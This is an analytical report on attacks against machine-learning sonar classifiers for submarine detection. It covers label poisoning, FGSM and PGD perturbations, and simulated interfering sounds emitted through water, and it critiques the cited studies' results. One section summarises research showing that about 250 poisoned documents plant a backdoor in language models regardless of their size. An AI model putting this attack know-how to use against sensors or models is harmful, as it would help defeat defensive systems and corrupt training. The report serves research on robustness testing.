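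This is in effect a clean-label attack, but it avoids the main difficulty of such attacks in the laboratory, where they need many altered examples. Cai and colleagues had to poison 9% of the data to get average success rates of 81% and 73%. Their dataset had ten words of roughly equal frequency, and they altered only clips of the target word. If the 9% refers to the whole dataset, as their poisoning rate does elsewhere, they altered about nine-tenths of that word's clips. Few attackers could do that to someone else's collection, but a submarine crew controls how its own boat sounds in every recording it knows is being made.

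Submarine crews have always had reasons to hide their normal sound, so it is plausible that they would do it to mislead a trained model, but no public source shows anyone doing so. It would also be hard to do reliably, because the crew has to know when someone is listening and passive sonar gives no sign of its presence. A single good recording made without the crew's knowledge would show that the other recordings don't represent the boat.

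### Small classes and small updates

The poisoning rate for a whole dataset is a poor measure of an attack on a small class. Suppose a navy has 10,000 recordings, of which 200 are submarines, and 20 of those are labelled "background". The poisoning rate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, but 20/200, or 10%, of the submarine recordings are mislabelled.

The effect of that 10% depends on which recordings are mislabelled. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual penalty, tends to give a sound a submarine score close to the fraction of similar training recordings labelled "submarine". If the 20 bad labels are spread evenly over clear submarine recordings that resemble nothing else, the score for such a sound falls from about 1 to about 0.9, and the system still reports a submarine. But suppose 25 recordings of a quiet submarine resemble 20 recordings of plain background. The submarine's score is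 25/45, or 0.56, just above a threshold of 0.5. Five flipped labels lower it to 20/45, or 0.44, and the system misses the submarine. Real networks do not group sounds this neatly, but the example shows why a few wrong labels could matter most for the quietest submarines, which analysts are also most likely to mislabel by accident.

Public collections have small classes too. *Advancing Robust Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* leaves out three ShipsEar classes because they are too small to divide into training, validation and test sets. In the much larger collection by Cao and colleagues, 3,834 of about 1.12 million labelled ten-second clips (0.34%) come from vessels that broadcast the type "military". Their rules allow up to 1,500 one-minute clips from a single ship, or 9,000 ten-second clips. One ship that broadcast a false type and spent enough time near the hydrophones could in principle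 contribute more clips than all the genuine military vessels combined.

An update can use even less data. If operators collect 50 new recordings during a mission and mislabel five, 10% of the update is wrong. The harm depends on how engineers retrain the model. If they combine the new recordings with the 10,000 old ones, the five mislabelled recordings make up about 0.05% of the training data. If they adjust the existing model using only the new recordings, the five make up 10%. This difference matters in practice because SensorMAX involves rapid retraining.

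### Does the share or the number matter more?

In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model did not grow with the size of the training dataset. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Until recently most researchers reported poison as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker needs more bad examples as the dataset grows.

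Their main experiments used a simple backdoor in text, and they left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. The comparison with sonar also fails because the datasets differ so much in size. A set of 250 documents is a tiny fraction of a language model's training data, whereas 250 recordings would outnumber the entire submarine class in the example of 10,000 recordings.

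The audio experiments by Koffas and colleagues are equally consistent with the view that the number of poisoned clips matters and the view that their share of the target class matters. The same 80 poisoned clips were used in both versions of the dataset, where they made up 0.59% and 0.21% of the training data, and the experiments found no significant difference. But the larger version had more words, not more clips per word. Each word averaged about 2,100 clips in one version and 1,900 in the other, so the poisoned share of the target class hardly changed either.

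Other figures are less impressive relative to the size of the target class. Fortier and colleagues needed to poison only 0.85% of their data for a single target, but that was 1,062 segments, all labelled as one person. The average speaker in their training set had about 21 genuine segments, so the target's poisoned segments probably outnumbered the genuine ones by fifty to one.

The form of poisoning probably determines whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. A backdoor trains the model to respond to a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data. Adding clean recordings does not counteract that association, so the number of poisoned examples should matter more. With flipped labels, correctly labelled recordings of similar sounds do counteract the false ones, so the share of false labels among similar recordings should matter more. If so,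 a navy could dilute false labels by recording the same quiet submarine more often, but could not remove a backdoor that way.

Researchers could test this at little cost on public recordings of ship noise. They would keep the number of poisoned recordings fixed, gradually add clean recordings of the same class, and check whether the attack still works.

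## Small changes to the detector's digital input

An attacker without access to the training data can still attack the finished model by adding a small computed change, called an adversarial perturbation, to its input. An attacker with logical access changes the spectrogram directly, after the signal processing and just before the classifier. This does not alter the model's parameters, so the model gives its usual answers again once the attacker stops. In laboratory tests on ship recordings, such changes cut one classifier's accuracy from over 90% to zero.

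### Why a small change is enough

The simplest kind of classifier is linear. It multiplies each spectrogram value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and reports a submarine when the total score s is above zero:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the spectrogram has 1,000 values and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. The attacker lowers each value by 0.1 where its weight is positive and raises it by 0.1 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by about 0.001, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. A recording that scored 0.5, and so counted as a submarine, now scores −0.5.

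Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because most of its effects cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each of the 1,000 values moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The computed change is about 32 times as effective, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of values. For a spectrogram of 512 by 128 values, the ratio would be 256. A classifier can therefore work well in a noisy sea and still fail when an attacker makes a much weaker, deliberate change.

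Neural networks are not linear, but a small enough change to a given spectrogram has a roughly linear effect on the output, so the attacker can use the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. The gradient has one number for each spectrogram value, giving how fast the penalty for a wrong answer rises as that value rises. Engineers use gradients in training to adjust the network's parameters so that the penalty falls, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the spectrogram so that the penalty rises.

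### Two ways to compute the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))

Here x is the original spectrogram, x̂ the altered one and y the correct label. The model f_θ and the penalty L are the same as in the training formula. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the spectrogram. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and ε sets how much each value in the spectrogram changes. For the linear classifier, this formula gives exactly the attack described above, with ε = 0.1.

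One step can miss the best change, because the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues developed in 2017, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y))]

The counter t numbers the steps, and α is the step size. If a step moves a value more than ε from its original, the projection Π sets it back to the limit. With ε = 0.06 and α = 0.02, a value of 0.50 could rise to 0.56 in three steps. A fourth step in the same direction would take it to 0.58, and Π would return it to 0.56.

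Both formulas use the parameters θ, so these are white-box attacks. They are also untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong answer. To get a particular answer, such as "background", the attacker replaces y with that label and lowers the penalty instead of raising it. The methods are not limited to spectrograms. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) applies both to signals from an array of sensors, with one version of the attack targeting detection and another targeting the estimated direction of the source.

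### Attacks on ship-noise classifiers

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* as the first study of its kind in the field of identifying vessels by their sound. They work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and a national defence research programme supported the study.

The researchers attacked four networks. ResNet18 and DenseNet169 are convolutional networks, which build up an answer from small patches of the spectrogram. STM and UATRT are Transformers, which relate distant parts of the spectrogram directly. The researchers cut the ShipsEar and DeepShip recordings into five-second clips, trained the networks on 70% of them, and attacked the remaining 433 clips from ShipsEar and 3,000 from DeepShip. The ShipsEar clips had four vessel classes and one background noise class, and the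 DeepShip clips had that collection's four ship types. Without an attack, every network's accuracy was over 90% on ShipsEar and about 78% or higher on DeepShip.

The table gives each network's accuracy on ShipsEar for several step sizes.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.06 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Over 90% | 84.5% | 13.2% | 83.8% | 25.4% | 6.9% |
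| DenseNet169 | Over 90% | 67.9% | 5.5% | 53.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| STM | Over 90% | 31.6% | 20.1% | 23.3% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | Over 90% | 15.9% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract reports that accuracy fell by about 70% for all models under the stronger iterative attacks. On ShipsEar, that is close to the smallest drop, which was 71 percentage points for STM. Every other model lost at least 83 points. On DeepShip, PGD reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT nearly to zero.

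Some of the errors resemble the ones that matter for submarine detection. In Feng and colleagues' ResNet18 examples, an attack made the model classify a vessel from the group of fishing boats, tugs and dredgers as "background noise", which is a missed detection. It also made the model classify background noise as a large ship, which is a false alarm. The attacks were untargeted, so the researchers did not choose these errors. They report accuracy over all classes rather than how often the model missed a vessel, so mistaking a tanker for a cargo ship counts as a successful attack even though it would not help a submarine.

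The starting accuracy may also be too high, because clips from the same recording may have ended up in both the training and test sets. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) warns that near-perfect ShipsEar scores should be treated with caution for this reason. It cites a study that kept the recordings apart, where ResNet18 reached only 63.96%. Attacks would probably still bring such a model close to zero, but part of the large drop may be accuracy that the model never had on unfamiliar ships.

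#### Which network held up best

Feng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are more robust to small changes and STM to large ones. The claim about STM is doubtful. Background noise makes up 96 of the 433 test clips, so a model that always answered "background" would score 22.2%. STM scored less than that under every PGD attack with a step of 0.02 or more. Its accuracy also rose slightly, from 17.8% to 18.7%, when the step grew from 0.05 to 0.06. If the overall limit grew too, the worst possible change was at least as damaging as before, because a larger limit permits everything a smaller one does. The attack probably failed to find that change.

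The comparison between the two kinds of network is uneven because the researchers normalised the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the Transformers. Relative to the signal, a step of 0.01 was therefore twice as large for the Transformers. A fairer test compares Transformers at a step of 0.01 with convolutional networks at 0.02. Under PGD, ResNet18 then scores 53.6%, STM 23.3%, DenseNet169 12.0% and UATRT 8.1%. ResNet18 still does best, but convolutional networks no longer have a general advantage. The paper also omits the number of PGD steps and the overall limit on the size of the change, so nobody could repeat that attack exactly.

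#### Features and normalisation

The same problem affects one of the paper's two suggested remedies, which is to normalise the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5. The networks generally kept more accuracy with the larger value, and the researchers think the smaller one may amplify high-frequency perturbations. A simpler explanation is that a step of 0.06 is 6% of a standard deviation of 1 but 12% of a standard deviation of 0.5. If so, the remedy is mostly a change of units, and an attacker could cancel it by doubling the step.

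The other remedy replaces the spectrogram with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the overall shape of the spectrum. To compute them, the processor groups the frequencies into bands, takes the logarithm of the energy in each band and applies a cosine transform, which packs most of the information into a few numbers. Without an attack, the networks were about as accurate with MFCCs as with spectrograms, at roughly 90% to 92%. Under attack, they kept more of their accuracy with MFCCs than with spectrograms, especially at steps below 0.04. Feng and colleagues suggest that the compression dampens changes to part of the spectrum.

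MFCCs may well help a little, but the advantage shrank as the changes grew. At 0.06, the convolutional networks fell below 20% and the Transformers below 30%. A change of 0.06 in MFCC units is also a different physical change from 0.06 in spectrogram units, so some of the benefit could again come from the scale. The cosine transform is also a fixed formula, so an attacker who knows that a detector uses it can compute gradients through it.

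#### Whether anyone would notice

Feng and colleagues call changes of up to 0.06 imperceptible. If the spectrogram is in decibels and its values have a standard deviation of 10 decibels, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.6 decibels, which would be hard to see on a screen. The paper's pictures support this, since the researchers found the original and altered spectrograms nearly indistinguishable up to that size.

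Their second argument, that people could not hear the change, is weaker. It rests on measured signal-to-perturbation ratios of 14 to 25 decibels, but they altered spectrograms and never turned them back into sound, so there was no altered audio to hear. The measurements also look odd. With FGSM, a step six times as large should lower the ratio by 20 log₁₀ 6, or 15.6 decibels, but the reported ratios fall by only 7 to 8.4 decibels.

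An altered spectrogram may not match any possible sound. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a real sound cannot change the values in one window without affecting the next. An attacker with logical access can ignore this constraint, which is one reason these results are weak evidence about perturbations sent through the water as sound.

Logical access also removes some of the protection that a tracker normally gives. A change computed for one clip may not work on the next, but an intruder with this access can compute a new change for every clip. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per clip, which takes a fraction of a second for a small classifier.

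### Attacks on sonar images

In their 2024 review, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, Aubard, Madureira and colleagues found only four papers on adversarial attacks, including the one by Feng and colleagues. Another of the four, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), presents a training method that helps a detector cope with noise, rather than an attack. The other two describe attacks on models for side-scan sonar, an active sonar that makes images of the seabed on both sides of a vehicle and is used to find mines, wrecks and pipelines. These images are very different from the recordings of machinery noise used to detect submarines, but both kinds of data are noisy and have few training examples.

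Ma, Jiang and Yu tried to make the altered images physically plausible in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023). Their attack uses a Lambertian model, a standard description of how a rough surface scatters incoming waves, to split each image into three parameters. It changes those parameters in the direction that raises the penalty, then rebuilds the image from them, whereas most attacks change pixels freely. On a three-class dataset, the one-step version cut the accuracy of a ResNet-101 network to 7.31% and the iterative version cut it to zero. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded in about 97% of cases.

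The restriction makes it harder to dismiss the result as an effect of images a real sonar could not produce. However, the attack only simulates image formation, and nobody placed an object on the seabed that would produce the altered image in a real sonar.

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) measured how small a change could make a detector fail. They used a network that finds walls in side-scan sonar images from a Portuguese harbour. They allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to a fraction ε of its value, and searched for the smallest ε at which the network lost a detection or assigned the wrong class. The median was 0.0073, so in half the cases changing each pixel by 0.73% or less was enough. Retraining on attacked images, a defence known as adversarial training, raised the median to 0.0137.

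Changes that small might be lost when the image is stored in an ordinary format. In an image with 256 grey levels, a 0.73% change to a pixel at level 60 is less than half a level, so rounding to whole levels would remove it. The figure could also understate the change needed to hide a wall, because Aubard and colleagues attacked only the network's most confident box, and another box might still have marked the wall.

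*ROSAR* also compares a natural disturbance with a computed version of it. In a storm, waves lifted the sonar out of the water and left black lines across the image. *ROSAR* imitated these lines by using PGD to dim the pixels on randomly placed lines, and dimming of about 4.6% or less fooled the network in half the cases. On images from the real storm, where the lines were completely black, the network still found 74% of the marked areas, compared with 82% in clean images. The two sets of images also differ in sonar frequency and range, so the comparison is rough. The result fits the linear example, in which a computed change does far more damage than a random one of the same size.

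### From one model to another

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the model. Without it, the attacker can compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. The linear classifier is a rough guide to when this works. If the weights of both models are equal in size but only a share p of them agree in sign, the change has 2p − 1 times its full effect. With 60% agreement, the attack that moved the score by 1.0 moves it by only 0.2, and with 50% it has no effect on average.

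Even weak agreement helps an attacker when the input is large. With 65,536 values and 51% agreement, the attack keeps 2% of its full effect, about five times what random noise of the same size would typically achieve.

No public study appears to have measured how well attacks transfer between classifiers of ship noise or other passive sonar. *ROSAR*, the closest sonar study, computed conspicuous patches on one detector, YOLOv5, and used them to retrain another, YOLOX, but does not report how often the patches fooled YOLOX.

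Attacks on radar classifiers can transfer between different kinds of neural network, but their success depends heavily on the method. *MAS-PD* (2025) describes an attack on Transformers that classify radar images, designed to transfer to other models. The attack succeeded 67.14% of the time on average against convolutional networks, while other methods stayed below 40%. In audio, attacks transfer poorly between models that take the raw waveform and models that take a spectrogram, so a wrong guess about a detector's signal processing could make an attack fail.

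Feng and colleagues' results suggest that, in sonar too, a change tuned to one network would probably lose much of its effect against another, though they did not test this. Their heatmaps, which mark the parts of the spectrogram that most affect an answer, differed from network to network. On the same ShipsEar clips, ResNet18 relied mainly on the ships' frequency features, while DenseNet169 drew on background noise. The attacks also pushed the networks towards different wrong answers.

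An intruder with logical access may not need a transfer attack. Anyone who can write to the classifier's input has a fair chance of being able to read the model file too, which would make the attack white-box. An intruder who can see only the classifier's outputs could still query the live system. If each query replaced one live five-second clip, the 1,000 queries that Vassilev and colleagues give as a rough upper limit would take about 83 minutes, and the crew might notice the odd outputs during that time.

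### A roundabout way to hide a submarine

An intruder who can rewrite the spectrogram has simpler options than perturbing it, and some are harder to notice than shutting the detector down. The intruder could replace the spectrogram with an old one of empty sea, or delete the classifier's report before it reaches the screen. Neither requires knowledge of the model, whereas a perturbation can fail if the model differs from the one the attacker expected.

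A small change has an advantage over a large one only if somebody looks at the altered data. Suppose the crew's display uses the same spectrogram as the classifier. If the intruder replaced it with a spectrogram of empty sea, the tones of a tanker that the crew can see from the bridge would vanish too. A small perturbation would leave the tanker's tones visible, but it would also leave the submarine's, and a trained operator might spot them. If the display uses separate data, nobody sees the altered spectrogram, so the size of the change hardly matters. Making the change small also doesn't help against software that compares digital fingerprints of the data at each end of a link, since changing a single value alters the fingerprint.

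The perturbation is therefore useful in a narrow case, where the crew would notice a strange spectrogram but relies on the classifier to find the submarine in a normal-looking one. This is plausible for a crew that monitors eight sonobuoys at once. The resulting error also looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, which could delay an investigation. For most intruders, though, the objection seems right, and the high success rates in these studies are a poor guide to how navies will lose track of submarines.

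The same experiments make more sense as tests run by the defender, who has full logical access to the model and knows everything about it. Engineers working on other sensors already use them this way. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on target recognition in radar images, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD within a stated limit and calls this a widely used measure. This kind of test can reveal a weakness that tests with recorded sea noise would miss, because random noise almost never produces the worst combination of small changes.

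Such a test can prove that a model is fragile but not that it is safe. *ROSAR* counts a detection as robust if PGD fails to break it within two minutes, and acknowledges that this gives no formal guarantee. A stronger attack or a longer search might have succeeded. The suspiciously steady results for STM may also be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model.

The ocean also changes sound by more than a small limit on each value allows. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a review, calls the assumption of bounded perturbations invalid for the complex way sound travels underwater, and gives thermoclines as an example. These are layers where the temperature changes sharply, which bends the path of sound. A thermocline could weaken a submarine's tone by 20 decibels, far more than the 0.6 decibels in the earlier example. A classifier that passes a PGD test at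 0.06 might still miss that submarine, so a navy would need to test for these ocean effects as well.

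## Deceptive sound sent through the water

An attacker who cannot reach the detector's computer or its training data can still add sound to the sea. This attacker has less control than an intruder who edits the spectrogram, because the water alters the sound on its way to the sensor. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, simulated this attack at the US Naval Postgraduate School and made three neural networks misclassify almost every sound in the test. Their simulation gave the attacker several advantages that a real submarine would lack, and nobody appears to have published a trial in real water.

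### Jamming, masking, decoys and computed sound

Navies have long used sound to mislead each other. A jammer emits loud noise that makes a sonar temporarily useless, and the hunting side notices. Masking hides one sound under another, as when a submarine stays close to a noisy merchant ship. Both raise the noise level NL in the sonar equation. Reducing the signal excess by 10 decibels requires a tenfold increase in the total noise power at the sensor, and the crew would see a whole band of the spectrogram brighten.

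A decoy creates a false sonar contact away from the submarine without changing the submarine's own sound. During the Cold War, the US Navy built a Mobile Submarine Simulator, a torpedo-shaped vehicle that imitated a submarine's sounds. Decoys and masking noise work on human listeners as well as software because they change the sound that both rely on.

An attacker can compute a sound to fool only the classifier. This sound can be much weaker than the submarine's noise, and it leaves the submarine's tones on the display, where a trained operator could still find them.

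| Method | What the attacker emits | Intended effect | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or masking | Loud noise | The submarine's tones disappear in the noise | Which frequencies the hunters use |
| Decoy | An imitation of a submarine | The hunters pursue a false contact | How a submarine sounds to the hunters |
| Adversarial perturbation | A weak, computed sound | The classifier gives the wrong answer | The model, the positions and the sound paths |

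None of these methods involves breaking into a system or altering a file, and the detector processes the sound as its engineers intended. Some would therefore call them all deception rather than cyberattacks. That description fits jamming and decoys, but it fits a computed sound less well, because the attacker derives the sound from the model and uses it to exploit mistakes in what the model learned. Vassilev and colleagues include physical attacks of this kind in their taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The name affects who looks for the attack. Network-security staff would find no trace of it in their logs, and a sonar crew trained to recognise decoys might see only ordinary background noise.

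### A submarine, a loudspeaker and one detector

In the scenario that Bassett and colleagues simulated, a submarine wants to pass a fixed detector unnoticed. A separate sound source, the interferer, plays a sound that should make the detector's network conclude that no submarine is there. The wave equation describes how both sounds travel:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + a(t) δ(x − xₐ) + s(t) δ(x − xₛ)

Here u is the sound pressure at each place and time, and c is the speed of sound. The term c²∇²u describes how a pressure difference at one point spreads to the water around it. The last two terms represent the sound sources, where a(t) is the sound the interferer emits at position xₐ and s(t) is the sound the submarine emits at xₛ. The δ symbols confine each source to a single point, or very nearly.

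The detector records the pressure u at its own position and turns it into a spectrogram X. The attacker then wants the sound a(t) that makes the network's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f_θ(X), y), where X follows from a(t) through the wave equation

The model f_θ, the correct label y and the penalty L have the same meaning as in the digital attacks, and the attacker again uses the gradient. But here the attacker controls only a(t), and the physics determines the resulting X.

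The interferer's sound adds to the submarine's in the water, but it affects some parts of the spectrogram more than others because the detector measures energy in decibels. If the interferer's sound arrives with a tenth of the amplitude of the submarine's tone, it changes the level at the tone's frequency by less than one decibel. At a frequency where there is only noise, and the noise is as weak as the interferer's sound, it can double the amplitude, which adds six decibels, or cancel the noise almost completely. A weak sound can therefore greatly change the quiet parts of a spectrogram while barely changing the tone that an operator would look for.

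#### Why the loudspeaker's range matters

No loudspeaker can emit every frequency. Low frequencies are especially difficult underwater because the source has to move a lot of water. If an attacker designed a sound that relied on a 20 hertz component the loudspeaker could not produce, the detector would receive a different sound. Bassett and colleagues therefore allowed only frequencies between 100 and 6,000 hertz. Their spectrograms end at 3,000 hertz, so only the lower limit had an effect.

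One example shows that this restriction did little to help the detector. The submarine's tone was at 70 hertz, below the interferer's range, so the interferer could neither cancel nor cover it. GoogLeNet, one of the three networks, was 95.7% confident that the original sound was a submarine, but only 0.01% confident after the interferer's sound was added. The spectrograms with and without the interferer's sound look almost the same, and one of the few visible differences is at about 1,150 hertz, far above the tone. The network must have based its answer partly on regions of the spectrogram that contained no submarine sound.

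#### The tests and their results

The researchers started with three existing networks trained to recognise photographs: Inception V3, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. They retrained only the final layers to classify spectrograms. Each training sound was a pure tone at one of 80 frequencies, from 10 to 800 hertz in steps of 10. Tones up to 400 hertz counted as the submarine and higher tones as harmless. The networks trained on 3,200 noisy spectrograms, and the attack used a separate set of 800, half of them labelled as submarines.

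| Network | Accuracy without the interferer | Accuracy with the interferer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% |

These figures combine missed submarines with false alarms. Half of the 800 sounds were from submarines, so zero accuracy means that Inception V3 and GoogLeNet missed all 400 submarine sounds and reported a submarine for all 400 harmless ones. VGG-19 classified one of the 800 sounds correctly. Zero accuracy is the best possible result for an attacker, but the attacker had to compute a separate sound for each error.

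Many of the sounds were weak. For a 260-hertz submarine tone, an interfering signal with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude (20 decibels lower) cut Inception V3's confidence that the tone came from a submarine from 99.0% to 0.01%. For the 70-hertz tone, the interferer was nearly 20 times weaker. In many cases the researchers could not distinguish the added sound from background noise on the spectrogram, but they did not report a test of how well people could do so.

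### The attacker knew the noise in advance

The test spectrograms all contained random noise, and the networks handled it well when the interferer was absent. But the researchers computed a new sound for each spectrogram after its noise was fixed. An attacker at sea would have to play the sound before knowing what the noise at the detector would be. The noise from waves, shrimp and distant ships keeps changing, so a sound tailored to one second of noise would be mixed with different noise in the next.

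Bassett and colleagues did not test a finished sound against new noise or vary the noise level, so their results do not show how much environmental noise would reduce the attack's success. This is probably the most serious gap between the simulation and a practical attack. They suggest designing a single sound that works in any background noise, but leave that to future work.

The simulation also made the detector's task unusually easy by scaling the noise to the strength of the submarine's sound in each frequency band, so a more distant submarine would be no harder to hear. In the sea, the noise does not get quieter when the submarine moves away. The review *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* reports that near commercial routes, shipping noise dominates between 10 and 1,000 hertz, a range that contains all 80 tones in the simulation.

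Speech research gives a rough idea of how much stronger a deceptive sound must be to withstand unknown noise. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any phrase they chose. A little random noise undid the effect, and an alteration had to be about 10 decibels stronger to withstand it. If the same increase applied to the 260-hertz example, the interferer would be 10 decibels weaker than the submarine instead of 20, and so easier to notice. This is only a guess, because the 10-decibel increase comes from speech recognition and one kind of artificial noise.

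Some evidence suggests that one sound can work on many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations that each fooled audio classifiers on a wide range of recordings, with success rates above 80%. They added the perturbations digitally to recordings made in air, so the result does not show that they would still work after travelling through seawater.

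### A small and simple sea

The simulated sea is a flat square, 100 metres on each side. The detector is about 78 metres from the submarine, and the interferer is on the line between them, 8 metres from the submarine. The submarine and the interferer stay still. A real US Virginia-class submarine is about 115 metres long, which is longer than a side of the square, and at this range its propeller and machinery could not be treated as a single point.

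The missing third dimension may matter least of the simplifications. Sound loses 10 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance when it spreads in a plane and 20 when it spreads in all directions. But the submarine and the interferer are at nearly the same distance from the detector, so adding the third dimension would weaken both sounds by nearly the same amount.

The interferer's position on the direct line matters more, because both sounds reach the detector from the same direction and over almost the same path. This is the best arrangement for the attacker. If the interferer were off to one side, an array of hydrophones could use beamforming to weaken its sound relative to the submarine's. The simulation has a single receiver, which cannot determine a sound's direction.

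The simulation also has no surface or seabed, so it leaves out their echoes. *A Multi-task Learning Balanced Attention Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2025), a study of sonar classification, explains that these echoes spread the received signal out in time and space. In shallow water they can keep arriving for more than 100 milliseconds, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*. One window of the simulated spectrogram lasts 10.7 milliseconds, so a click meant to alter one window would affect about nine.

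An attacker who knew the echoes exactly could include them in the same calculation, but they depend on the waves, the seabed and the water temperature, and they keep changing. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A scheme to analyze the influence of ocean sound propagation*, describe variation over time, place and frequency as a severe problem for passive sonar classification even without an attacker. Including the echoes would also make the calculation take longer. Bassett and colleagues solved their wave equation in a few seconds and expect a more realistic one to need several hours on specialised computers. Their shortcut requires only one such solution if the detector does not move.

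Small errors in position could also spoil the attack. At 1,150 hertz, the wavelength is 1.3 metres. If the interferer drifted 66 centimetres closer to the detector, its sound would arrive half a cycle early and weaken a sound the attacker had planned to strengthen. A current of 10 centimetres a second moves a floating object that far in under seven seconds. The submarine moves too, and at five metres a second, about 10 knots, it would cover the whole distance to the simulated detector in 16 seconds.

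The attacker also had complete knowledge of the network. The researchers had both Inception V3 and GoogLeNet but report no test of whether a sound computed for the first would fool the second, so the study provides no evidence about a black-box attacker. The networks' task was also easy and artificial. They had to classify single steady tones as low or high.

The spectrograms also had coarse frequency resolution. A 10.7-millisecond window can separate tones only if they are at least about 94 hertz apart, so it cannot show the fine lines that sonar operators rely on. A classifier trained to use those lines might be harder to fool with a weak broadband sound, or it might have other weaknesses, but nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of classifier.

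### A sound that is right for one sensor and wrong for another

A navy rarely relies on one hydrophone, and a sound has a different strength at each. Suppose the submarine and the interferer emit equally loud sounds in open water, where sound spreads in all directions and its level falls by 20 log₁₀ r with distance r. Sensor A is 1,000 metres from the submarine and 500 metres from the interferer. The interferer's sound arrives stronger by

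20 log₁₀(1,000/500) = 6 dB

At sensor B the distances are reversed, so the interferer's sound arrives 6 decibels weaker than the submarine's. A balance between the two sounds tuned for sensor A is therefore off by 12 decibels at sensor B, where the interferer has a sixteenth of the relative power that the design requires. Turning the interferer up by 12 decibels would correct the balance at B but make its sound 12 decibels too strong at A, where the crew might notice it.

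The timing is wrong as well. Sound travels at 1,500 metres a second, so it takes a third of a second to cover the extra 500 metres. The interferer's sound therefore reaches A a third of a second before the submarine's, and reaches B a third of a second after it. If the attack depends on how the two sounds line up, their alignment shifts by two-thirds of a second between A and B, which is more than 60 of the simulation's windows.

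In radio, too, an interfering signal designed for the path to one receiver tends to affect only that receiver, but engineers can also design a single signal to fool several at once. A submarine's navy could try this, but it would need to know every sensor and the path to each. It is unclear whether a signal designed to fool several sensors would stay weak enough to escape notice.

The attacker could also keep the interferer close to the submarine. At eight metres, the relative level of the two sounds would vary by only about 0.14 decibels among sensors a kilometre away in different directions. Their relative timing would still differ by up to about 10 milliseconds between a sensor ahead of the submarine and one behind it. Mounting the interferer on the hull would remove most of that difference, but anyone who located the interferer would then also have located the submarine.

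How much that risk matters depends on how loud the interferer is. An interferer 20 decibels weaker than the submarine adds 1% to the total sound energy, and with simple spreading a listener would have to come ten times closer to hear it than to hear the submarine. One as loud as the submarine doubles the energy, and a listener can hear it from just as far away. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025), which covers finding hostile sound sources near data centres on the seabed, notes that existing methods often assume cooperative sources and work poorly with a single steady tone at close range, so finding the interferer may take some effort.

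All of this assumes the attacker knows where the sensors are. A sonobuoy that only listens gives no sign of its position and drifts with the current, so a submarine crew would seldom know enough to tune a sound for it. A hydrophone fixed to the seabed is a more plausible target, because a rival could learn its location over the years and measure how sound travels in the area. The rival would still need a copy of the classifier or a good substitute. A decoy works without either, which is a strong reason to expect decoys first.

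### From loudspeakers in air to a test at sea

Speech researchers have moved from digital attacks to attacks played aloud, which gives some idea of how quickly attackers might overcome the obstacles. Carlini and Wagner succeeded in every case when they fed altered recordings straight into the recogniser, but the recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. They expected later work to overcome this. They also found that making the recogniser transcribe nothing, which resembles hiding a submarine, was easier than making it produce a chosen phrase.

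*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes how to create a deceptive sound meant to work in rooms the attacker has never measured. The method averages the attack over echoes recorded in many different places and limits the added sound to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz.

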